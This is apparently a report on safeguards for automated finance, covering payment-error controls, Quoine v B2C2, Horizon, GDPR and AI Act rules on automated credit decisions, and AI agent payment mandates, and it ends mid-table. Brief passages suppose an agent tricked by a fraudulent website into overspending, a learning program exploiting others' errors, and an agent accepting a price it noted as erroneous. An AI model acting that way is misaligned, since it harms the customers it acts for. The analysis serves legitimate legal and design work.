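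For errors of that kind, the second person should enter the result they expect instead of the instruction. If Citibank's software had required them to enter how much money should leave the bank, any of the three would have entered $7.8 million, and the software could have compared this with the $902 million it was about to send. The same check would suit payments prepared by an AI agent. The customer could enter the amount and the payee before the agent shows the payment, and the bank could stop the payment if they didn't match.

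Fewer alerts would have given the London trader a better chance of noticing the one that mattered. A single message with the basket's total value would have been more useful than 711 lines about individual shares. But having fewer alerts isn't enough. The only warning Citibank's checker saw was useless because it didn't include the amount. The London trader's final confirmation did include the amount, but it appeared just after the trader had dismissed 711 other messages. An alert is more likely to get attention if it appears only when something is seriously wrong and shows clearly what will happen, but someone can still click past it.

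Hard limits don't depend on anyone's attention, and they have the best record in these cases, but they stop only what exceeds them. Under New York's $4 billion limit, a trader who meant to sell $58 million could still have sold more than 60 times as much. London's $2 billion limit on each order was too high to block most of the basket's 349 orders, and Citigroup later cut it to $250 million. A limit can also be tied to the transaction instead of being a fixed sum. Revlon had sent Citibank only enough for the interest, so a rule against paying lenders more than the borrower had supplied would have blocked the $894 million while still allowing larger payments that the borrower had funded.

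People can weaken hard limits too. In March 2020, when the pandemic was making share prices volatile, Citigroup loosened a control that suspended trading in a share after its price moved by 5%. It raised the threshold to 15% and didn't review it until after the error in 2022. The old setting would have suspended more of the orders in that error. On another system, which quoted prices to clients, traders changed a limit on trade size about 985 times in 14 months without the approval that the firm's policy required, and raised it in 31 of those cases. In 2021 the firm's technicians switched off a check that duplicated another one, but a software bug switched off several other controls with it. The system then sent about 600 orders a second for a single client's trade, and had generated more than a million by the time staff stopped it. Changes to the limits therefore need approval and testing,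 as Knight's new router code did.

Delayed release means holding an approved payment for a while before sending it. In the Revlon case, paying the $7.8 million one day late would have cost the lenders only about $1,070 in total, at an interest rate of 5% a year. A delay would have been harder to justify for the London trader, who needed to sell shares quickly because the client's trade had already exposed the bank to a fall in prices. A delay also helps only if someone checks the payment during it. Staff approved the $81 trillion credit for processing at the start of the next business day, and no one noticed the error before then.

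A delay can let someone compare what a payment will do with what it is meant to do while there is still time to stop it. Citibank's checker found the Revlon error within about 40 minutes of starting his morning comparison. If he could have run the same comparison on the pending payment the evening before, he would have seen that $902 million was about to leave the bank and that Revlon had sent $7.8 million to cover it.

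## Quoine v B2C2: who answers for trades made only by software

On the night of 19 April 2017, two companies' software made a series of trades on a Singapore cryptocurrency exchange at about 250 times the market price. The exchange cancelled the trades the next day, and the seller sued. The courts had to apply the law of mistake, which depends on what people know, to trades that nobody on either side had known about when they were made. In Citibank's suit against Revlon's lenders, by contrast, the judges could ask what people on each side had believed about the payment.

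### How a password change led to the trades

Quoine owned the exchange and was also its main market maker, a trader that continually offers to buy and sell so that others can always trade. It accounted for about 98% of the exchange's market-making trades, according to the trial judgment, *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (Singapore International Commercial Court, 2019). Quoine's software copied prices from other exchanges and used them to place orders. On 13 April, Quoine changed the passwords on several critical systems but forgot to update this program, so the program lost access to outside prices and stopped placing orders to trade ether for bitcoin. The alert that should have warned staff was switched off, and nobody noticed for six days, while Quoine's old orders gradually ran out.

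Two customers, the firm Pulsar and the trader Yu Tomita, had borrowed ether from Quoine. The exchange's software constantly estimated what it would cost them to buy the ether back, using the sell orders then on the exchange. Suppose a customer owes 100 ether and has 5 bitcoin. At 0.04 bitcoin each, the ether would cost 4 bitcoin, so the loan is safe. If those orders disappear and the next ones are at 0.06, the ether would cost 6 bitcoin and the software classifies the customer as unable to repay, even though the price on every other exchange is still 0.04.

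Late on 19 April the software reached this conclusion about both customers and began buying ether on their behalf at the best price available, however high. It used up Quoine's last orders at about 0.04 bitcoin, then accepted other traders' offers at between 0.05 and 1 bitcoin. At 11.52pm new offers arrived from B2C2, an English market maker, at 9.99999 and 10 bitcoin. The software accepted them because nothing cheaper was available.

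B2C2's program, written almost entirely by its director Maxime Boonen, normally calculated its prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange. It would have stopped if there were too few orders to calculate from, so Boonen gave it a fallback price, which was 10 bitcoin for selling ether. He chose this figure in June 2016. Earlier versions had used a number close to infinity, and then about 50. He wanted a price so good that B2C2 "would not regret it" if someone accepted, but not so high that an exchange would reject the order.

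### One trade in numbers

At 11.29pm, before the fallback price took effect, B2C2's program sold 46.8384 ether at 0.03969496 bitcoin each. These figures come from an earlier ruling in the case, the Singapore International Commercial Court's *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (2017). The sale brought in:

46.8384 × 0.03969496 = 1.86 bitcoin

At the fallback price, 23 minutes later, the same amount of ether would have brought in:

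46.8384 × 10 = 468.38 bitcoin

That is 252 times as much. B2C2's program valued a bitcoin at $1,200 for its internal checks, so the proceeds would have risen from about $2,200 to $562,000.

Altogether, B2C2 sold 309 ether for 3,092.5 bitcoin, worth $3.7 million at that rate. At the 11.29pm price it would have received 12.3 bitcoin. The trial judge counted seven trades and the appeal court counted 13, probably because the exchange filled some of B2C2's seven orders in parts.

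A simple check that a customer had enough money for a forced purchase would have prevented nearly all of Pulsar's loss, but Quoine's software didn't make one. Quoine's chief technology officer admitted in court that this was poor design. Pulsar had only 13.5 bitcoin in its account, enough to buy 1.35 ether at the fallback price, but the exchange deducted more than 3,000 bitcoin. B2C2's program did limit how much ether it sold in each order, but the limit ignored the price, so it didn't protect a buyer from paying too much.

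Boonen saw the trades the next morning and at 6.15am emailed Quoine's support team under the heading "Major Quoine database breakdown", asking them to call urgently. Quoine cancelled the trades and returned the bitcoin to its two customers, although its own terms described a filled order as "irreversible". A month earlier it had posted a notice on its website saying it might cancel trades made at an "aberrant value". The courts held that this notice wasn't part of the contract, because Quoine hadn't done enough to bring it to users' attention.

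### Whose knowledge counts

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal readily accepted that two programs can make a contract without their owners knowing at the time. It cited an old English case about a car park ticket machine. The car park's owner makes an offer by leaving the machine ready for use, and a driver accepts by putting in money, even though no employee knows the driver is there.

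Quoine's main defence was that the contracts resulted from a mistake. People who agree to a bad price are normally bound by it, unless they were mistaken about a basic term of the contract and the other side knew it. If a shop accidentally offers a £900 laptop for £9 and the buyer realises, the buyer can't insist on paying £9. In Singapore, a court can also cancel the contract if the buyer didn't realise but should have, but only if the buyer also behaved unconscionably. Both rules depend on what the other side knew or should have known, and at 11.52pm nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades.

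Four of the five appeal judges, led by Chief Justice Sundaresh Menon, decided that the relevant knowledge was that of the programmer, Boonen. B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produced the same output, so its behaviour followed from choices Boonen had already made. The majority asked whether, when he wrote the program, he knew or should have known that only someone making a mistake would accept the fallback price, and whether he meant to take advantage of that. They also counted anything he learned between writing the program and the trades. Otherwise a trader could discover a fault on an exchange, leave the program running to profit from it, and rely on not having known about the fault when writing the code.

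On the facts, this test favoured B2C2. The trial judge, Simon Thorley, found that Boonen knew the exchange might run out of orders and hoped to profit if it did. But Boonen thought a trade at the fallback price was unlikely, and had never considered what might happen to customers with loans. Thorley found the programming the most troubling part of the case, but called it "opportunistic" and not sinister.

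The majority rejected Quoine's defence mainly because everyone involved had chosen to trade this way. Quoine wanted the court to imagine the traders meeting face to face just before the deal, and to ask whether they would have agreed to it. Menon considered this "wholly artificial". The traders had given up the chance to look at each trade and hadn't negotiated a right to cancel one afterwards. Two legal scholars had objected that a programmer can't know about a mistake that hasn't happened yet. The majority replied that it is enough for the programmer to foresee the type of mistake.

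The majority also held that Pulsar and Tomita had made the wrong kind of mistake, because their assumption that the exchange would work properly concerned the circumstances of the contract and not its terms. That holding might have defeated at least part of Quoine's defence without any ruling on programmers, so the case is a weaker precedent on that point than it first appears.

Quoine had therefore broken its contract with B2C2 and was liable for the consequences of its forgotten password update. Thorley had refused to make it hand over the bitcoin itself, because the price had risen so much since 2017 that this would have caused Quoine substantial hardship. He left the amount of compensation to a later hearing.

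### Lord Mance's dissent

Jonathan Mance, a retired British judge who sat on the appeal, would have let Quoine cancel the trades. He wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords". He asked what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades and of market conditions that night, and found the answer in Boonen's email about a database breakdown. Mance objected that the majority's test was almost impossible to meet, because Quoine had to show that Boonen believed in advance that every trade at 10 bitcoin would be a mistake. He also objected that the test left out the most telling evidence, which was that nothing had happened in the wider market to explain the price.

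Mance would have treated the contracts as voidable, meaning they stand unless the mistaken party has them set aside. A court can refuse to set them aside if an innocent third party has since bought the property. This was a practical concern because B2C2's software had sold almost a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges before Quoine reversed the trades, but nobody argued that these sales should prevent the reversal. Mance also thought that Quoine's carelessness shouldn't decide the case, since a digger cutting through a cable could have caused the same thing.

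The majority's rule gives traders certainty, but it favours firms whose programmers don't think much about what could go wrong. Boonen's position was strong partly because he had never worked out who might end up paying 10 bitcoin. A more thoughtful programmer, who realised that the payer would probably be the victim of a fault and kept the price anyway, would have been more likely to lose. The law treats deliberately ignoring the obvious as knowledge, but that wouldn't affect a programmer who never thought of the question.

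Mance's test works best when the error is enormous. On the same night, the exchange's software bought some ether at 0.05 bitcoin, about a quarter above the usual price, and some at 1 bitcoin, 25 times the usual price. A reasonable trader would recognise the purchase at 1 bitcoin as an error but might take 0.05 for an ordinary jump in a volatile market. Exchanges can avoid this uncertainty by agreeing with users in advance how far a price may move before the exchange cancels a trade. Quoine tried to do this with its notice about aberrant values, but the notice gave no figure.

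Mance seems to have the better argument, because the trades were made at 250 times the market price and cancelling them would have taken only a windfall from B2C2. The federal appeals court in New York later reasoned similarly when it asked what a prudent investor would have made of Citibank's payment. The majority's strongest reply is that these were professional traders who could have negotiated a right to cancel. This is less convincing for an ordinary customer using an AI agent, who is unlikely to negotiate anything.

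### Software that finds its own price

The majority's rule covers deterministic programs. Thorley expected the law to develop further, particularly for a computer that might be said to have "a mind of its own".

Suppose B2C2 had replaced its fallback price with a program that learns from experience. The program tries different prices when an exchange has few orders, and very high ones occasionally succeed because forced purchases go through at any price. It then starts asking for 10 bitcoin whenever orders run low. The program would be systematically exploiting other people's misfortunes, as Quoine accused Boonen of doing, but no person would have planned this, since the programmer only told it to make a profit.

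Under the majority's rule the trades would probably stand. Quoine could argue that the programmer should have foreseen what such a program might learn, but it would also have to prove unconscionable conduct. It would have a better case if someone at B2C2 had looked at the results, understood where the profits came from and left the program running, so the rule unfortunately gives firms a reason not to study their own software closely.

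The court's definition of "deterministic" doesn't solve the problem either. Engineers can set up a trained AI model to always give the same answer to the same input, which would satisfy the definition, but they may not know what that answer will be until they run it. The majority looked to the programmer because the programmer had decided what the program would do, and the programmer of a trained model often hasn't decided that.

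With an AI agent, it is hard even to say who the programmer is. The engineers who trained the underlying model know nothing about a particular trade and work for neither side, while the customer may have typed only one sentence of instructions. The agent might write in its working notes that a price looks like an error, and then accept the price anyway. If nobody read the note, a court following the majority would have to decide whether it counts as anyone's knowledge. Mance's test avoids these difficulties because the judge considers what a reasonable trader would have thought, and doesn't need to know how the software reached its decision.

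### The UNCITRAL model law

In July 2024, the United Nations' trade law commission, UNCITRAL, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting that covers both deterministic software and software that learns. It is a template and has no force until a country enacts it. Under the model law (UNCITRAL, 2025), a contract isn't invalid merely because no person reviewed it. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, whatever the software does counts as the act of the person using it, even if the result was unexpected. The guide published with the law describes automated systems as tools with no will of their own.

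Suppose a firm with six employees tells its purchasing agent to buy a £900 laptop and the agent orders 1,000 of them, for £900,000. Under the main rule, the order is the firm's. If the firm's country had adopted article 8, which is optional, the shop couldn't rely on the order when the firm could not reasonably have expected it and the shop knew, or should have known, that the firm didn't expect it. An order for 1,000 laptops from such a small firm should make any shop suspicious. If the agent had instead bought one laptop of the wrong model, the shop would have had no reason to suspect anything, and the firm would have to pay.

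The model law doesn't cover claims against the company that supplied the agent, so the firm would have to use other law to recover its money from that company. It also doesn't settle whether a bank must refund a customer whose agent makes a bad payment, which is a matter for payment law.

UNCITRAL also considered a rule on whose state of mind counts when software acts alone, the question that divided the judges in Singapore. One suggestion was to look at how people designed the system and the circumstances in which they deployed it. The commission left the rule out because national laws differ so much, and judges will have to decide case by case.

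| Test | What the court asks | Boonen's fixed price | A price the software learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority in Singapore | What did the programmer, or anyone running the program, know before the trade? | Trade stands | Trade probably stands, unless someone noticed the pattern |
| Lord Mance | What would a reasonable trader who knew the facts have thought? | Quoine can cancel | Quoine can cancel |
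| Article 8 | Could the buyer have expected this, and should the seller have known that the buyer didn't? | Unclear | Unclear |

Article 8 gives an unclear result. Pulsar could hardly have expected to pay 250 times the market price, but the article doesn't specify when B2C2, the seller, must have known that. If B2C2's knowledge matters only at the moment of the trade, the court must again ask what a trader knew while asleep. If it also matters the next morning, when B2C2 wanted to keep the bitcoin, Quoine would probably win. B2C2 could also have argued that Quoine's term on irreversible orders overrode article 8, which applies only if the parties haven't agreed otherwise.

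Businesses can settle some of this in their contracts. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) offers standard terms for doing so, although in May 2026 it was still a working draft that the European Law Institute had not approved.

### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

B2C2 and Quoine each hired an expert, and the experts agreed on how B2C2's program set its prices. The sub-postmasters who ran local branches of the British Post Office were in a much weaker position because they couldn't inspect Horizon, the Post Office's accounting software. Errors in Horizon created false shortfalls in their branch accounts, and the Post Office held them liable for the missing money. More than 900 people were wrongly prosecuted, according to Legal Cheek's *Legal presumption in spotlight*. Many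 went to prison for theft or false accounting, and many lost everything they had.

Criminal courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it wasn't, as the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains. Previously, a 1984 law required proof that the computer was operating properly, according to Computer Weekly. If a defendant can show that the software may have been faulty, whoever is relying on its evidence must prove that it was working. But sub-postmasters needed evidence from inside the Post Office's Horizon system to show this, and they could see only the figures it produced. Probable Futures, a research project that responded to the ministry, wants prosecutors and software developers to be required to prove that a system is reliable.

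The ministry asked for evidence on reform between January and April 2025. It was considering a change for evidence that software generates, including AI, but not for evidence that a device only records. That distinction could be hard to draw in a case like Horizon, because a branch's balance is calculated from recorded transactions, and the error could be in the calculation or the records. The government also warned that making prosecutors prove that every device works could slow down trials, according to National Technology News' *UK government to examine the presumption that computer evidence is always correct*. The public inquiry into Horizon published the first volume of its final report in July 2025. The presumption was still in force when Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* later called for urgent reform.

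## European law on automated lending and the right to human review

Like the sub-postmasters, a borrower who fails a credit check often can't see how the software produced its result. A mortgage is often the largest transaction a household makes with a bank, and a family wrongly refused one can lose the house. European Union law gives borrowers the right to have a person review some automated decisions and to learn how the software produced them.

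### What Article 22 forbids

Both rights come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. Article 22 applies when software alone makes a decision that has legal effects on someone or affects them in a similarly serious way. An introductory note to the regulation gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is worded as a right, but the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) reads it as a general ban on decisions made by software alone, so a lender can break it even if no customer complains. Software may decide alone only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person can contest the decision, give their view and ask for a human to intervene.

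Suppose a buyer in Ireland applies online for a €300,000 mortgage, and software refuses within a minute without any employee seeing the application. The lender could rely on the buyer's explicit consent, or argue that automation was necessary for the contract, although lenders issued mortgages long before software could assess applications. Alternatively, an employee could decide every application, treating the software's assessment as one consideration among several. Under the consent and contract exceptions, a person need only review the decision afterwards if the applicant asks, and many applicants won't.

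### When a score is already a decision

Banks often buy credit scores from another company, which makes it harder to say who decided. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, estimates how likely people are to repay by comparing them with others who have similar characteristics. A woman known in court as OQ was refused a loan after SCHUFA gave a lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to delete some that she believed was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but called the details a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information to its clients, who made the decisions.

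If that argument had succeeded, OQ could have been unable to get an explanation from either company. SCHUFA would not have owed her one because it hadn't made the decision, and the lender couldn't have given one because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores. The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, prevented this by treating the score itself as the decision, provided that the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer's loan.

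A bank therefore can't take such a score outside Article 22 by having an employee sign the refusal. The CJEU relied on how regularly refusal followed a low score and didn't ask how carefully anyone had read the file. This test is a sensible response to rubber-stamping, but it may also apply to decisions by a careful loan officer who agrees with the score because it is usually right.

The judges didn't say how much a bank must rely on a score to be relying on it "strongly". If one bank refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores and another refuses 60, the score almost certainly counts as a decision at the first bank but perhaps not at the second, even if both bought it from the same agency. The agency may not know how much each bank relies on its scores.

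The CJEU also left open whether SCHUFA had acted unlawfully. That depended on whether German law authorised its scoring, which the German court seriously doubted because the relevant provision covered the use of scores but not their calculation.

### An explanation for a €10 phone contract

In the next important case, an Austrian phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was in fact good. A lender could refuse someone a mortgage because of the same kind of assessment.

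An Austrian court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet owed CK "meaningful information about the logic involved", and another court had to decide what that meant in practice. The CJEU's press release on its judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says the company must describe the procedure it actually applied so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough, because few customers could understand it. A better explanation might show how different data would have changed the result.

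For the Irish buyer, this could mean learning that the application would have passed with an income of €62,000 instead of €55,000, or without a missed payment in 2024. If the missed payment belonged to someone else with the same name, the buyer would know what to dispute, whereas a score alone wouldn't reveal the error.

A credit agency can object that an explanation would expose trade secrets. It must then show the disputed information to a court or the data protection authority, which weighs the customer's right to an explanation against the agency's interest in secrecy. National law can't automatically exclude the customer's right whenever a trade secret is involved.

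### The AI Act covers the loan but not the payment

The GDPR mostly helps a borrower after a refusal. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets duties that companies building and using AI must meet before anyone applies for a loan. Annex III of the Act classifies evaluating people's creditworthiness and giving them credit scores as high-risk uses. According to Recital 58, this is because these systems determine who can get money, housing, electricity or phone service, and may repeat old patterns of discrimination.

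Article 14 of the Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Overseers must be able to interpret the output, override it and stop the system, and they must be aware of automation bias. But the article doesn't require a person to approve every loan. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) points out that the article relies on people to oversee algorithms effectively, although studies have found that they often do it badly.

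A lender can't escape the high-risk category by adding a human. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) base the classification on what a system is for, and treat human oversight as a duty that follows from it. There is an exemption for narrow or preparatory tasks, but not for systems that profile people, and the SCHUFA judgment treats credit scoring as profiling. The guidelines were still in draft when consultation on them closed in July 2026, according to Mondaq's *Who Bears Responsibility For AI In Arbitration?*

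| What the AI does | High-risk under the Act and the draft guidelines? |
|---|---|
| Scores a person applying for a mortgage | Yes |
| Assesses a person for an overdraft on a payment account | Yes |
| Scores people only for holiday loans | No |
| Assesses a company's finances for a business loan | No |
| Values the house that secures a mortgage | No |
| Looks for forged payslips in loan applications | No |
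| Sends €400,000 to the seller's solicitor | No |

Annex III is a closed list that doesn't include making payments, so an ordinary payment is not high-risk, whatever its size. The draft guidelines call payment services "essential", but this matters only if AI assesses a customer's creditworthiness before the service is provided. An AI agent could send a buyer's life savings to the wrong account without coming under Article 14, while software that assesses the same buyer for a small overdraft would be covered. The legislators were mainly worried about people being unfairly shut out of services, which is a different harm from a misdirected payment.

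The Act exempts fraud detection even when it is part of a loan application. Its rules apply to predicting whether an applicant will repay, which is a different task from checking whether a payslip is genuine. The exemption applies only if detecting fraud is the system's main purpose, so a lender can't relabel its credit model as a fraud model. The exemption is still generous, because the European Commission would let the lender use the fraud system's output in its credit assessment. An honest applicant whose payslip looks forged may therefore be refused a mortgage, just like one with a low credit score. Article 22 of the GDPR has no such blanket exemption, so that applicant may still be entitled to human review.

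### The delay to December 2027

Lenders were supposed to meet the high-risk duties from August 2026. A few days before the deadline, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI took effect and moved the date to 2 December 2027, according to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*. The duties hardly changed. In June, banks had welcomed the prospect of a delay (Clancy, 2026, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*).

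For some systems the delay could last much longer. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* explains that the duties will apply to systems already in service on that date only if their design later changes significantly. A lender that introduces a scoring system in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design might never have to comply for that system. It is unclear whether retraining the model on newer borrowers would count as a significant change. Meanwhile, borrowers must rely mainly on Article 22 and the two CJEU judgments.

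### Britain drops the general ban

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but relaxed its rules on automated decisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Most of the Act's remaining data protection provisions took effect on 5 February 2026, according to the *Statement on the commencement of the Data (Use and Access) Act (DUAA)* (2026) from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards".

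A British lender can now let software refuse a mortgage without showing that automation was necessary, that the law authorised it or that the applicant consented. Tighter limits still apply to sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin. The lender must tell applicants about the automated decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask. An EU lender has to justify using automation by necessity, legal authorisation or consent, but its applicants get similar safeguards, so refused borrowers may notice little difference between the two systems.

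The British text is clearer about what counts as human involvement. Under the UK version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), a decision is solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in making it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision came from profiling, and ministers can make regulations describing cases that do or don't qualify. In a draft impact assessment for its new guidance, the ICO (2026) cites evidence that organisations apply the test inconsistently. A lender that overestimates its employees' involvement may wrongly conclude that its customers have no right to a human review.

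### Professionals overseeing a biased AI

An experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). First, 528 people in Italy and Germany acted as applicants for loans and jobs. In the lending task, each applicant received a loan worth €4.30, which tripled in value, and then chose how much, if any, to give back to the lender. In the hiring task, they added up numbers for five minutes.

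The researchers used the results to train two kinds of AI to predict who would repay or work well. The "generic" AI used gender and nationality, while the "fair" AI left them out. The generic version strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. It was also more accurate, at 92% in the lending task compared with 85% for the fair version. The researchers didn't test the models on a separate group, so both figures may be too high.

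They then recruited 1,411 professionals, about half from banking and half from human resources. Each chose between two applicants 12 times, and earned money according to how one of the chosen applicants had performed. 460 worked without AI, 474 saw advice from the fair AI and 477 saw advice from the generic one. The advice included a grade for each characteristic, so participants could see how much gender had counted. The researchers also warned those who saw the generic AI's advice that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

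| Advice | Gender | Nationality |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Favoured women | Favoured Germans |
| Fair AI | No bias against men | Bias remained |
| Generic AI | Favoured men | Favoured Germans |

Participants were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one, but they didn't follow either very closely. Even when the gap in grades was large, they chose the applicant with the better grade only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most would have earned more by always following the AI, so this looks more like algorithm aversion than automation bias.

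Even advice with so little influence can turn a bias in favour of women into one against them. Suppose loan officers make 10,000 choices between a man and a woman who are otherwise equal, and the AI always recommends the man. If officers would choose each sex half the time without the AI but follow its advice 55% of the time, men get 5,500 loans and women get 4,500, which is 500 fewer than they would get without it. Yet the bank's records would seem to show vigorous oversight, because officers rejected the AI's advice in 45% of cases.

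Other experiments have found much greater obedience, including the research reported in Norton's (2026) *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*. The type of choice may explain part of the difference. In a University of Washington experiment on biased hiring advice, described in HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, the qualified candidates had equal credentials, so participants had few reasons besides the advice to prefer one of them.

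Returning a few euros in a game is very different from repaying a mortgage, and loan officers usually judge applicants one at a time. The payment scheme also rewarded participants for using gender if it helped them predict repayment, though real lenders also want to be repaid. In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 of the professionals, participants put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

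The EU Policy Lab (2025), the team at the Joint Research Centre behind the study, concluded that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The participants had much of what Article 14 requires, since they could interpret the advice, knew its weakness and were free to reject it. Removing gender from the model worked better than warning people about it. Lenders should therefore test the model before using it and compare the final decisions for different groups, because employees can add biases of their own. The AI Act's other requirements for high-risk systems, on risk management and data, may protect borrowers more than human oversight does.

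In an experiment described in Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024), adding a person made people more willing to use automated decisions but made those decisions less accurate. In Dietvorst and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, giving people a little control over the model improved their predictions.

### What review can still offer a borrower

Supporters of human review can accept all of this and still want review, because accuracy isn't its only purpose. In *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, the lawyer Thomas Helbing links Article 22 to human dignity and says it protects people from becoming the "mere object" of a machine's decision. Someone who has lost a house because they were refused a loan may reasonably want a person to listen to their case and take responsibility for the decision. HIIG, a German research institute that studied lending, also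 considers human judgement indispensable, particularly in ambiguous cases.

Review after a complaint is also more promising in practice than routine approval, because the reviewer may get information the AI did not have. An employee handling a complaint may learn that the missed payment belongs to someone else, or that the applicant started a better job last week. The people the Joint Research Centre tested saw the same information as the AI and could not talk to applicants. At Citigroup, the people who caught the errors had looked at different information from the earlier checkers. Reviewers would also have fewer cases to read, which should reduce approval fatigue.

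The reviewer also needs the power to change the result. An employee at SCHUFA can correct a score but can't grant the loan, while an employee at the bank can grant the loan but may not know why the score is low. An applicant could therefore be refused a mortgage even with a person responsible at each company. The law doesn't guarantee anyone credit, so the applicant bears most of the harm from a wrongful refusal, either paying more elsewhere or losing the house they wanted to buy.

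Contesting a decision can also take far too long. OQ complained to the data protection authority in October 2018, and the CJEU ruled in December 2023, five years later. Few sellers would wait even five weeks for a buyer, so a lender's review is useful only if it finishes while the house is still for sale.

Complaints are also much better at revealing individual mistakes than discrimination. A woman among the 500 who lost loans in the example above would probably find nothing wrong in her file, because her data would be correct and a person would have made the final decision. Only someone who compared thousands of decisions would see the pattern, and an individual borrower has no way to do that.

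## Payments by AI agents: how customers set limits in advance

People who let an AI agent make payments can set its limits in advance through a mandate, whereas borrowers can usually object only after software has rejected their loan applications. In 2026, European banks began testing such agent payments with real money.

### Santander buys a T-shirt

On 2 March 2026 the Spanish bank Santander and Mastercard announced what they called Europe's first live end-to-end payment by an AI agent. The agent bought a T-shirt in Spain, according to The Independent's *Santander and Mastercard complete live payment executed by AI agent* (2026). Santander sent the payment through its live systems using Mastercard Agent Pay, a service that lets agents pay by card, and the company PayOS coordinated the steps (Santander, 2026).

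Three months later, in *Europe is Building the Foundations for Trusted Agentic Commerce*, the Mastercard executive van de Walle (2026) listed Santander among 36 banks and card companies that had completed such tests. The customers approved payments with passkeys, which use the same fingerprint, face or PIN that unlocks a phone. The agent shopped on Priceless.com, which Mastercard itself runs.

Santander says the service lets agents pay "within predefined limits and permissions". Its announcement doesn't state the price of the T-shirt, the agent's limits, or whether anyone approved the final purchase.

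The test showed that a bank's ordinary systems can process an agent's payment. It provided little evidence about whether the limits work, because neither company reports having the agent try to exceed them, for example by attempting a £60 purchase with a £50 limit. They don't report testing a fraudulent shop, a wrong item or a disputed payment either. Santander called the purchase a pilot, not a commercial launch.

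### From a request to a payment

Google has published a detailed design for mandates, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2). One example in the documentation for AP2 is a customer who wants two concert tickets near the main stage as soon as they go on sale, for no more than $1,000. The customer may be asleep or at work when that happens. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes how the purchase would work:

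1. The agent turns the request into a list of limits, such as the seller, the acceptable tickets, the maximum price and an expiry time. The customer reads the list on a secure screen and approves it with a fingerprint or a similar check.
2. Software behind the screen adds a digital signature, a code calculated from the text with a secret key. If anyone later changes $1,000 to $10,000, the signature no longer matches. The mandate also identifies the agent, so that a thief who copies it can't use it with another one.
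3. When the tickets go on sale, the agent fills a basket, and the seller signs a record of the contents and the price.
4. The agent adds its own signature to a final version with the exact payee and amount. It presents this, along with the customer's mandate, to whichever company holds the customer's card details, which could be the bank.
5. That company compares the purchase with the limits. If it passes, the company issues a token, a stand-in for the card number that it can restrict to this purchase. The seller and its payment processor make their own checks, the bank approves or refuses the payment, and the processor and seller send out signed receipts.

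AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* treats the agent as a potential attacker, so it requires ordinary code, which gives the same answer every time, to run the secure screen and all the checks. A fraudulent website might trick the agent into trying to spend $5,000, but it can't make the checking code raise the limit. This makes the mandate a hard limit, the kind of control that worked best in Citigroup's errors.

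The first step is the weak point, because the agent writes the limits that the customer signs. The code can check a seller, a ticket number or a price, but it can't check whether a ticket is "near the main stage". The agent has to turn that request into a list of specific tickets, and a customer in a hurry may not notice that the listed tickets are for the back. The signature then proves only that the customer approved the list, even if it doesn't match the request.

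Developers can also confuse the units of a limit. AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines the limit on each payment in cents, so 20000 means $200. Yet an example on the same page gives a limit of 100.50, which makes sense only in dollars. A developer who followed the example could build software that reads 20000 as $20,000. The trader in London who typed 58 million into the wrong field made a similar mistake.

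### How Visa, Mastercard and Google differ

Google released the version of AP2 for purchases made while the customer is absent in April 2026 and gave the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for signing in securely. The FIDO Alliance (2026) is using AP2 and a Mastercard design called Verifiable Intent to develop common standards. Mastercard's design lets a bank trace an agent's action back to the customer's authorisation, according to van de Walle. In a test with the Dutch bank ING and the payments company Worldline, Mastercard kept the customer involved in the final purchase decision and marked the payment as made by an agent.

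Visa's rules focus on the company that provides the agent. According to the lawyers' summary in Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, this company must register with Visa, verify the customer's instruction, keep the agent within that instruction and preserve records.

| | Google's AP2 | Mastercard | Visa |
|---|---|---|---|
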